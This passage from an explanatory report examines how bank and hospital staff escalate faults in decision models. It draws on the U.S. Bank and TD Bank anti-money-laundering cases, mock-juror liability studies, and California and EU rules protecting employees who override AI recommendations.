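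## Reporting a faulty model: compliance alerts and escalation in banks

Overriding a recommendation doesn't fix the model, so someone also has to tell the people who run it that it is wrong. Hospital staff rarely report even much simpler faults. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 166 problems that interrupted the nurses' work, such as missing medicines, supplies or information. In 93 percent of cases the nurse worked around the problem and did nothing more. One who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took some from another unit, which may then have run short. Only 7 percent of responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even though mentioning it to a manager would have counted.

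These nurses worked hard. Of the ten the researchers followed for an entire shift, nine stayed an average of 45 minutes late without pay. But their units had no spare time to trace the causes of problems, and most of the nurses interviewed enjoyed solving problems on their own. Seventy percent thought their manager expected them to cope alone. A sense that speaking up was futile also mattered. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

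About a third of the observation took place in one small hospital, so the 93 percent is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. The study also predates today's models, but the habit it describes could easily carry over to them, because overriding a model is also a quick fix.

Suppose a lender's model misjudges school bus drivers, who earn nothing in the summer, and wrongly recommends refusing 40 of them a month. Ten loan officers see four cases each and override three. The bank makes 30 good loans, so its repayment records look healthy, and the ten drivers it turned away don't appear in them. Each officer remembers three odd cases, and nobody sees all 40. If the bank judges the model by the final lending decisions instead of the original recommendations, the officers' corrections make the model look better than it is.

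A useful report would therefore describe the kind of case the model gets wrong. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations often respond to a failure with an instruction such as "escalate this case", which leaves the faulty rule in place. They propose that staff compare a case where the rule worked with one where it failed and record the fact that made the difference. For the bus drivers, that fact is whether the employer pays all year, which the bank can check across thousands of files. Li and Zhao offer no evidence yet that their method works in practice. They also warn that a permanent record of failures that names people can make staff less candid.

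### How alerts turn into a staffing bill

Compliance analysts depend on reporting faults even more than loan officers do, because the worst errors of their software are alerts that never appear, which leave analysts nothing to override. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so software selects some for review. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* on TD Bank describes the usual steps. The bank writes rules, called scenarios, for patterns such as large cash deposits, and the software issues an alert when transactions meet a rule's conditions. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or escalates it for further investigation or a suspicious activity report. Other tools score how unusual a transaction is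 for the customer, and the bank chooses the score that triggers an alert.

This threshold also determines how many investigators the bank needs. In the invented example below, each investigator can handle 50 alerts a month.

| Score that triggers an alert | Alerts a month | Investigators needed | Cases worth reporting | Share of the added alerts worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 10 | 250 | 50% |
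| 80 | 1,500 | 30 | 550 | 30% |
| 70 | 3,000 | 60 | 700 | 10% |
| 60 | 6,000 | 120 | 760 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 would require twice the staff to find 60 more cases, so a bank could reasonably decide against it. Keeping the threshold at 90 is much harder to defend, because 30 percent of the next thousand alerts below it would be worth reporting. Banks can estimate that share through below-threshold testing, in which investigators examine a sample of transactions that fell just short of the threshold.

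A bank can also fix the number of alerts and let the threshold move. If it allows 500 a month and its customers' activity doubles, the software still shows only the 500 highest scores. The bank then ignores cases it would have investigated before, though nobody has decided they are less suspicious.

### U.S. Bank: a cap that survived every warning

In a *Statement of Facts* agreed with the Department of Justice in 2018, U.S. Bank accepted that it had capped alerts from its monitoring software, SearchSpace, according to its staffing. One tool produced a fixed number of alerts each month, as the vendor had recommended, and the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the six busiest of its 22 other rules. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators. FinCEN concluded in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the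 bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

Staff had recognised the problem by 2005, when documents called the alert limits a "risk item" because they increasingly depended on staffing. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work wrote to the chief compliance officer that the number of suspicious activity reports would be 47 percent higher that year than in 2007, while staffing had grown by 15.6 percent. He described his staff as "stretched dangerously thin". Investigators had also tested 47 items just outside the limits, and 17 had led to a report, which is 36 percent, although the memo gave the figure as 26 percent. He asked for a meeting and got no answer. He sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

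The employee who managed SearchSpace and ran the below-threshold tests gave the next warning in November 2011, when he told the anti-money-laundering officer that 30 to 80 percent of the sampled alerts from four rules had led to reports. Rates that high appear only near the top of the invented table, which suggests the bank had set its limits far too strictly. Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to review more alerts but had nobody to do it. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

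The SearchSpace manager, who had measured the fault, helped to conceal it by giving a different reason in the committee's minutes. He wrote that most of the suspicious customers below the limit would eventually cross it and receive a review, although fewer than half had done so in the small analysis behind this claim. He left out the lack of staff partly because the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see the minutes, and he wanted to protect himself and his supervisor.

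A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed monthly number of alerts. The bank replaced it with a score threshold chosen to give about the same result, and monthly totals stayed between 380 and 610. In 2013 he and a new chief compliance officer drafted a presentation warning the chief executive that the caps could lead to missed reports. The bank had promoted the previous compliance chief, but he still oversaw this work, and he removed the references to caps. He had also rebuked the anti-money-laundering officer for putting concerns about unmonitored money transfers in an email.

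The caps ended only after people who had no part in them investigated. In early 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting alerts. The new anti-money-laundering officer then told a newly appointed chief risk officer that the regulator had not known about the practice, and that June the bank hired outside lawyers to investigate. When the bank re-examined six-month samples of past activity, it found another 24,179 alerts to review and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth more than $719 million. Some of these alerts and reports resulted from the unmonitored money transfers and other gaps rather than from the caps. The bank dismissed the SearchSpace manager in 2015, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

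In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff. The memos did little to change the bank's practice at the time, but years later they helped to show what he had known. A manager who fears such evidence has a reason to discourage written warnings, so an escalation route can easily fail if it depends on one manager's willingness to receive them.

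### TD Bank: warnings against a flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 over anti-money-laundering failures that lasted nearly a decade. It had limited its compliance budget under what it called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant departments were not supposed to spend more from one year to the next. It spent less on this work in the US in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26 percent. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software did not screen 92 percent of transactions. The unscreened transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, though many were low-risk.

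In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge cited their ability to keep costs flat. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) treats this as a sign that the pay system discouraged the senior US compliance officer from spending what the law required. TD admits the facts set out in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account.

Employees raised the gaps repeatedly, as the two documents show.

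| When | Who raised the problem | Whom they told | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Staff who wanted to monitor domestic electronic transfers | An executive in the parent group's compliance team | The executive rejected the proposal |
| 2019 and 2020 | An employee who pointed to the same gap and a similar one for cheques | Mid-level supervisors | The bank added no automated monitoring |
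| 2019 | Analysts who found suspicious cash withdrawals in Colombia | Senior compliance executives | The bank adopted none of their recommendations in the next 18 months |
| 2020 | Branch staff who reported enormous cash deposits | The team that handled branch reports | The team told some branches to stop reporting the same customers |
| 2020 and 2021 | Staff who wanted rules designed for the payment service Zelle | Mid-level managers | Managers put the project on hold, and the bank added one rule in 2023 |

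TD's monitoring of Zelle payments shows how a model can appear to cover a risk it almost never detects. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers. These flagged a personal account only if more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers passed through it within five days. Customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so triggering an alert would have meant using most of that limit in five days. Executives could still tell the OCC that the bank had rules to monitor Zelle.

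In May 2021, an analyst investigating possible human trafficking noticed that the bank's software had not flagged the activity, which another employee had reported by hand. The analyst gave a senior manager examples of what the bank was missing. FinCEN found no evidence that the issue reached executives or the board. Later that year, according to FinCEN, managers called new rules "regrettable spend" unless the bank absolutely needed them.

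Branch employees at TD Bank had a formal way to report suspicions, but the bank's replies discouraged them from using it. Da Ying Sze laundered more than $470 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day into accounts under other people's names. Some staff reported the activity, and one store manager told regional managers that tellers were uncomfortable handling it. In August 2020 the understaffed team that received the reports began telling branches that they need not report certain customers again unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank found the activity acceptable. Other employees never reported Sze, and he had given branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards, so the team's replies don't fully explain why employees failed to report him.

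TD's executives also knew what had happened to a competitor that stopped its below-threshold tests. In February 2018 the senior US compliance officer, then a deputy, told an oversight committee about the case, whose date and details fit U.S. Bank. She assured the committee that TD did a lot of this testing, but TD had effectively stopped by then. Over the next five years it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

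Prosecutors bring cases against banks that failed, so these two cases can't show how often banks ignore warnings. Not every request for more alerts is a good one, either. In 2019 a consultant told TD that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff were distracted from high-risk customers. But both cases suggest why analysts might hesitate to report a gap. If the bank fixes it without hiring anyone, the analyst's team gets a longer queue, and any target she has for closing alerts becomes harder to meet.

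### Complaints handled one at a time at Wells Fargo

To meet sales goals, branch staff at Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The case did not involve a model. The independent directors of the bank's board published an investigation in April 2017, which found that regional leaders had objected that the goals were unrealistic and produced accounts that customers neither needed nor used. Senior managers in the retail bank kept the goals high anyway, and even close colleagues were often afraid to disagree with the head of the division. Employees who objected still had to meet the goals and feared for their jobs if they fell short.

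The directors also criticised the bank's control departments for dealing with each complaint or lawsuit separately, so that nobody recognised the sales goals as a common cause. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over improper sales between 2011 and 2016. Each dismissal dealt with one person's conduct but did not change the goals set for the next employee. A bank that retrains an analyst after every missed alert, without asking why the software missed it too, would make a similar mistake.

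### Who has the job of challenging the model

Banks employ specialists for the "effective challenge" that US guidance describes. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that banks had relied on for 15 years. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 text on credit scoring. RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) explains that insurers and financial technology firms had also used SR 11-7 because it was the most concrete document available. Some firms' internal policies may therefore still cite it.

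The new guidance gives employees few requirements they can hold their bank to. The FDIC said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says the guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. That would include most credit scorecards and alert models. Banks should not read the guidance as permission to cap alerts, because the cases against U.S. Bank and TD Bank were brought under the Bank Secrecy Act, which guidance can't relax.

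Effective challenge remains mainly a task for specialists, and the lessons that Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* draws from the new text are for validation teams. Frontline staff can give feedback as users, but the 2011 text warned that users tend to focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay, and are less likely to question a result that benefits them. That description fits loan officers paid by volume.

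But specialists can fail too. The OCC had urged U.S. Bank since 2008 to have SearchSpace validated independently. In 2013 the system's manager was still writing the validation himself and asking a colleague to sign as its reviewer. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything", and remarked that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. Even an honest validator may know only what is in the bank's data. The TD analyst learned about the missed Zelle activity because a colleague noticed something odd and reported it, so validators need a dependable way to hear from such people.

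### The parts of a working escalation route

A report needs a named recipient who knows that they are responsible for it. In 2020 TD's senior US compliance officer regularly received reports that flagged companies in Sze's network for huge purchases of bank cheques. She didn't read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. The recipient also shouldn't be the only person who can act, especially if the repair would come out of their budget. At U.S. Bank, warnings stalled with the executive who had overseen the caps and made progress once they reached a new chief risk officer. Copying each report to internal audit or the risk department would give it a second reader.

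Banks also need deadlines for responding to reports. In 2020 TD's internal auditors found that the bank had no formal timetable for reviewing its scenarios and that many reviews had been outstanding since 2017. The findings were still unresolved a year later. A bank could allow five working days to acknowledge a report and 30 to decide what to do, with shorter limits for urgent harm. If the recipient misses a deadline, the report should go to the next level automatically. The employee then doesn't have to choose between dropping the matter and bypassing their boss, which many people believe they must never do.

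Someone on the escalation route must have the power to pause the model, or its faulty part, before the investigation ends. In lending, this could mean sending all bus drivers' applications to manual review. With alerts, switching off a bad rule can be worse than leaving it on. In about 2011 TD turned off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to test and adjust them, but they stayed off until late 2022. One of them would have produced about 161 alerts on an account into which a money-laundering group deposited $122 million. A pause therefore needs a substitute, such as manual checks, and an expiry date. The OCC's framework for examining generative and agentic AI, issued in November 2026, also covers whether banks have procedures to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework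 creates no new requirements for banks.

Whoever raised the problem should get an answer, even if it is no. FinCEN's order describes a TD manager who noted in 2019 that requests for more staff had gone unanswered for several quarters. Tucker and Edmondson found that managers heard about more problems when they were present on the unit, and they advise managers to follow through on what they hear so that staff keep speaking up. A good answer explains the decision and tells staff what to do in the meantime. For the bus drivers, the bank might write that it had found 38 similar refusals that month, that officers should review such applications by hand until it corrects the model in March, and that it still wants to hear about new ones.

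## Blame, liability and legal protection for staff who disagree

Answering reports promptly gives bank staff a reason to speak up, but it doesn't protect an employee whose disagreement turns out to be mistaken. If she overrides a correct recommendation, the log records that she rejected a warning the bank had paid for. Her employer can also blame her for following a wrong recommendation, because catching errors was her job.

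A nurse can be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for overriding a right one, and the blame is rarely equal. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation harms a patient four times as much as overriding a right one. By the earlier rule, she should override once she is more than 20 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. But suppose her hospital blames nurses three times as heavily for a mistaken override as for a mistaken agreement. If she applies the same rule to blame instead of harm, she will override only when she is more than 75 percent sure. Between 20 and 75 percent, overriding is better for the patient but exposes her to more expected blame.

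### What mock jurors decide

Researchers have begun to measure this kind of blame with invented malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, he had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Participants read one of five versions. One left AI out, and the other four gave different information about it.

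In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed. They were less likely to hold him liable when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had disagreed with him and found it, although his mistake was the same in both versions.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong seemed to reduce the blame. That makes sense, because ignoring a flag looks more reasonable if most flags are false. For example, a nurse accused of dismissing an alert from the ward sepsis model would want the jury to know that 89 percent of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

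In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research team then tested whether the radiologist's working method mattered. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with a suspected stroke. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist judged it normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened bleeding in the brain and caused permanent damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

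Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of participants found the radiologist at fault when he had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he had read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In both versions the radiologist overrode a correct warning and the patient suffered the same injury, but the second reading made him look more careful. A record of what a clinician thought before seeing the model's output may therefore protect her later, but reading every scan twice takes time, which counts against her under a volume target.

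In these experiments, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the clinician. An older experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), looked at clinicians who followed bad advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the advice had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce their risk.

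Together, the studies suggest that it is safest for a clinician to agree with an AI that recommends the usual treatment. That could encourage automation bias even in clinicians who trust their own judgment more than the AI's. It could also make medicine more expensive. One of the researchers told Penn State that patients face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests, and that everyone else pays through higher health spending.

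People who read a short account online may judge differently from jurors who hear days of expert evidence and a judge's instructions. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the standard of care as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. A physician who meets that standard is not negligent just because she rejected a recommendation that proved correct, but she can't use the model's advice to excuse care that falls below it. None of the studies tested nurses, loan officers or claims reviewers, most of whom have more reason to worry about how a manager will judge them than how a jury will.

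### Rules that require a person, and rules that protect one

Lawmakers have responded to AI with several kinds of rule that sound alike but do different things for an employee who disagrees.

| What the rule demands | Example | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A person must make or review the decision | US rules on denying health coverage | Whether the reviewer has time to look, and what happens if she refuses to sign |
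| The employer must leave room for professional judgment | California's AB 1979 | What happens to a clinician who uses that judgment |
| The employer may not punish disagreement | California's AB 2575, which the governor vetoed | Whether the employee's decision was a good one |

In the United States, federal regulations require a Medicare Advantage insurer that expects to deny care as medically unnecessary to first have a physician or other suitable health professional review the case. The Medicare agency told insurers in 2024 that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. Several states prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Utah's SB 319 requires health professionals to base coverage decisions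 on independent medical judgment instead of an AI's recommendation, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

These rules protect patients from denials that nobody reviewed, but they give the reviewer much less protection. If a medical director refuses to sign a denial and his employer then cuts his bonus, the insurer may still have followed the rule, since a physician did review the case. A medical director who signs everything can also satisfy the wording, unless a regulator or court looks at how he reached his decisions. The Lokken plaintiffs are trying to get a court to do that, but they rely on the promises in their insurance documents rather than on these rules.

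### AB 1979: room for judgment

California debated the other two kinds of rule in the same year, and on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other. The one he signed, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision support system's output informs a patient's care. These systems are AI tools that help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so a sepsis model would count. Providers also may not let AI alone perform work that the law reserves for licensed staff.

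CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows how legislators softened the duty over successive drafts. An early draft required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that a professional exercised judgment when approving it. A later draft required only that the professional retain the ability to exercise judgment. The final version dropped the ban on decisions based solely on the output and asked for reasonable steps. A hospital whose nurses accepted every alert without thinking might have broken the law under the early draft, but under the final version it can argue that the nurses were able to use their judgment and chose not to.

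The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and its members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI the week KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) appeared. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used. The California Hospital Association argued in its letter to the bill's author, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. The hospital association became neutral after amendments, which suggests that hospitals expect the final text to be tolerable.

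The new law lets the medical boards act against physicians who violate it, and licensing boards can seek a court order if a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. It does not ban retaliation. A nurse whose manager disciplines her for an override could cite the law as evidence that the hospital was supposed to respect her judgment, but she would have to seek a remedy elsewhere. An older California law might provide one, since it protects hospital staff who complain to their employer or a regulator about the quality of care. It applies more clearly to a nurse who reports that an alert is dangerous for dialysis patients than to one who skips a blood test without telling anyone.

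### AB 2575: protection for disagreeing

AB 2575 would have filled that gap for workers who provide direct patient care. The last version of the text, published by CalMatters (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on" their overriding a clinical decision support system's output or relying on it. The protection for reliance is unusual, and it is important because a hospital that told staff to use a tool could not then have punished them merely for using it.

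Under the bill, staff would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their licence and follow their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to accept the output or barred them from overriding it. If Melissa Beebe's hospital did require her to draw blood after the sepsis alert, the bill would have prevented it from disciplining her for breaking that rule. The hospital could have replied that the rule was an ordinary clinical procedure that happened to start with an alert, and the bill's wording does not clearly settle whether that is right.

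A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law. The commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or gone to court.

AB 2575 would also have barred a developer or hospital sued over AI advice that harmed a patient from arguing that a nurse's failure to override the advice was a "superseding cause", a later event that frees them from liability. They could still have presented evidence that the nurse shared the fault. A jury could, for example, have found the developer and hospital 80 percent responsible and the nurse 20 percent.

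Supporters said that staff needed both parts. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that the workers risk professional and legal blame when the advice fails. In a press release, National Nurses United (2026) described the liability clause as a way to stop companies from scapegoating whoever used the tool.

The opponents included Kaiser Permanente, the California Hospital Association and, more surprisingly, the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), they called the April version overly broad and impossible to implement, and said it would burden long-established tools such as medication safety alerts and take clinicians' time away from patients. Much of that criticism concerned a requirement to give staff detailed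 information about each system. The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing systems and extracting data from vendors. Enforcing the ban on retaliation would have cost the state a little over $300,000 a year. Legislators later removed the information requirement, so the university's estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the bill that reached Newsom.

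According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He endorsed the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to them. He did not discuss the liability clause, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), so the message does not show whether he would accept it in another bill.

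The objection about expertise has some merit, although the drafters had tried to address it. Under the bill, the commissioner had to decide only why the employer had acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it dismissed a nurse because her override was reckless, the commissioner has to decide whether the hospital really believed that, and the obvious way to test the claim is to ask whether the override was reckless. The state could keep the protection and have a panel of clinicians advise on that question.

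The word "solely" creates a different problem, mostly for the employee. A hospital that dislikes a nurse's overrides can usually find something else to hold against her, such as late paperwork. Amber Lynch's dismissal by naviHealth, which involved mixed reasons, would probably have failed the test even if the bill had covered insurers' reviewers. Under several American whistleblower laws, the protected act need only be a contributing factor in the employer's decision. That standard would cover more genuine cases, but it would also make it harder to discipline a careless nurse who had recently overridden an alert.

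Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had asked for. One of them, SB 947, may indirectly help staff who disagree with software. From July 2027, employers in California may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as supervisor reviews or work product. If a hospital's software scores nurses on how closely they follow its recommendations, a low score won't be enough to fire a nurse. But a supervisor who agrees with the score could still supply the other evidence.

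### What European law asks of employers

The EU's AI Act goes further than AB 1979 in describing what a human overseer must be able to do. High-risk systems must be designed so that the overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Firms that use these systems must also give the overseers they appoint authority and support, so a bank that technically allowed overrides but told its staff never to make them would have trouble showing that it complied.

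High-risk uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The list does not cover every model that a bank or insurer uses. For example, the credit-scoring category exempts software that detects financial fraud, and it does not cover scores for companies because it applies only to people.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A firm should check which date applies to each of its systems before telling staff that they have these powers by law.

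The Act places the duties on employers and doesn't give an overseer a personal right to keep her bonus or her job after an override. But it applies the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of its own infringements, so an employee whose bank penalised every override could report under those rules that the bank was depriving its overseers of real authority. She would be reporting a breach of law rather than disagreeing with one credit score.

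### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws were not written for routine disagreement. In one month, a loan officer might override a refusal because the applicant's recorded income is out of date, tell her manager that the model misjudges school bus drivers, and tell him that it seems to mark down women.

The table gives a general reading of the main laws that might protect her. The outcome in a real case would depend on the facts.

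| Law | Override over outdated income | Report about bus drivers | Report about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Consumer Financial Protection Act | No | Probably not | Yes, if she reasonably believes the model breaks a consumer finance law |
| UK: Employment Rights Act 1996 | No | Probably not | Yes, if she reasonably believes that it shows a breach of a legal obligation and that reporting it is in the public interest |
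| EU: Whistleblower Directive | No | Probably not | Only if the breach falls within the areas of EU law that the directive covers |

The American law in the table also protects an employee who refuses to take part in what she reasonably believes is illegal. An override can therefore be protected if she makes it because she reasonably believes that following the model would break lending law. An override made because an income figure is outdated isn't protected if the figure is just an error, as it usually is.

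Protection under other American laws depends on whom the employee tells. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud, including to a supervisor. A separate law protects employees of insured banks who give a federal banking agency or the Attorney General information about possible violations or gross mismanagement. That wording would fit an analyst who told a regulator about a cap on money-laundering alerts, but not one who only wrote a memo to his boss, as staff at U.S. Bank did.

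British staff have somewhat wider options. The Employment Rights Act also covers reports of danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. A British nurse who reported that a sepsis protocol was giving dialysis patients too much fluid could qualify. The Financial Conduct Authority requires larger banks and insurers to run internal channels that accept even broader concerns, including breaches of the firm's own policies. A claims reviewer could use such a channel to report that her quota made the promised human review impossible, but her legal protection from retaliation would still depend mainly on the Employment Rights Act, which is narrower.

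Almost none of these laws therefore cover an ordinary override, which leaves many employees in the United States exposed. Most American workers without a union are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. European and British employers generally need a fair reason to dismiss staff who have served a qualifying period, so a dismissal over one sensible override would be hard to defend there, even if no whistleblower law applied.

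### Protection by contract

A union contract can give American staff similar protection. Most such contracts require "just cause" for discipline, and an employee who thinks her employer lacked it can take the dispute to an independent arbitrator. The employer then has to justify the punishment, and she doesn't have to show that the model was illegal or even that her override was right. So an ordinary just-cause clause is more useful to a nurse who overrides an alert than any of the whistleblower laws, even if the clause doesn't mention AI.

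Just-cause protection still leaves a nurse unsure beforehand whether she could be disciplined for an override, because an arbitrator might decide that ignoring a protocol was just cause. A clause could remove some of that doubt by protecting any override that a nurse makes in good faith and within her licence, as National Nurses United has demanded. It would also need to cover appraisals, shifts and pay, since a hospital can discourage overrides without formally disciplining anyone.

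Nurses at Montefiore and other large New York hospitals went on strike in January 2026, and their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said that the resulting contracts included safeguards on AI. How much such safeguards help someone who disagrees with a model depends on the wording. For example, a promise to consult the union before introducing a tool gives nurses a say in which models they work with, but it does not help a nurse whose charge nurse insists on following one.

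Loan officers and bank compliance analysts in the United States rarely belong to unions, and supervisors generally have no right to bargain collectively, so union contracts rarely cover these employees. They depend instead on company policy, which their employer can usually change.

### The fear of being replaced

Staff may also stay silent because they think the model will eventually take their jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which backed AB 2575, said the bill would ensure AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The final text included no such guarantee, although an earlier version would have barred employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgment in patient care. Another law that Newsom signed requires employers to give written notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws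 protecting California workers from AI risks*.

The experiments and surveys on overrides did not measure how this fear affects disagreement with a model, so its effect has to be inferred. The most direct effect would be to make a penalty more harmful to the employee. In the earlier worked decision, a nurse with a 60 percent chance of being heeded and a 10 percent chance of a penalty gained slightly from speaking up (+1), assuming the penalty was a loss of 40. If layoffs have made other jobs scarce and losing this one would be a loss of 60, speaking up leaves her slightly worse off (−1), and she stays silent even though her manager's behavior has not changed.

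Fear of replacement could also discourage staff from reporting a model's faults more than it discourages them from overriding it. If a loan officer knows why the model misjudges bus drivers, the bank needs her a little less once she has explained the fault and the model has been corrected. Overriding each case herself without explaining why keeps the bank dependent on her knowledge, which may help her keep her job.

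Other employees might disagree more. If a reviewer can show her worth only by changing decisions, and she fears losing her job, she has a reason to change a few that were right. A bank could check for both effects by planting wrong recommendations and counting fault reports before and after it announces job cuts. If reports fell while staff caught the same share of planted errors, that would suggest they had stopped explaining the errors they saw.

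## How to set targets and reviews so that staff can disagree

A firm can promise not to punish staff for disagreeing with a model and still set targets that leave them worse off when they do. To fix this, it can list every target that affects the decision and work out whether each one encourages or discourages disagreement. It can then remove rewards for matching the model, budget time for doubtful cases, decide who may override the model, test the result and report back to staff. Researchers have studied only parts of this procedure, mostly in hospitals and laboratories, so a firm that adopts it should treat it as a trial.

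This invented example shows how the steps fit together. Ten reviewers at a health insurer decide whether to pay for more home nursing. Each has 60 cases a day. A model recommends approval or refusal in every case, and 8 percent of its recommendations are wrong.

### Which way each target pushes

The insurer's manager writes down the official targets, then asks the reviewers to make their own list without seeing hers. They may name pressures she left out, such as a ranking in the weekly email or a supervisor who asks about slow cases. The list should also include her own targets and her boss's, because these affect how managers respond to objections.

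| Target | Who has it | Effect on a reviewer who doubts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finish 60 cases a day | Each reviewer | Discourages any override, because disagreeing takes longer |
| Match the model in 95 percent of cases | Each reviewer | Discourages any override, even a correct one |
| Keep reversals on appeal below 5 percent | Team leader | Encourages approval, because patients don't appeal against approvals |
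| Cut spending on home nursing by 3 percent | Head of claims | Encourages refusal, whatever the model recommends |

To fill in the last column, the manager takes one case where the model wrongly recommends refusal and one where it wrongly recommends approval. For each, she works out how correcting the model would change every figure on the list. She needs both cases because the spending target gives staff a reason to correct a wrong approval but not a wrong refusal. If she skips this step, the override rate could look healthy even though nearly every override turns an approval into a refusal.

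### Judging reasons instead of agreement

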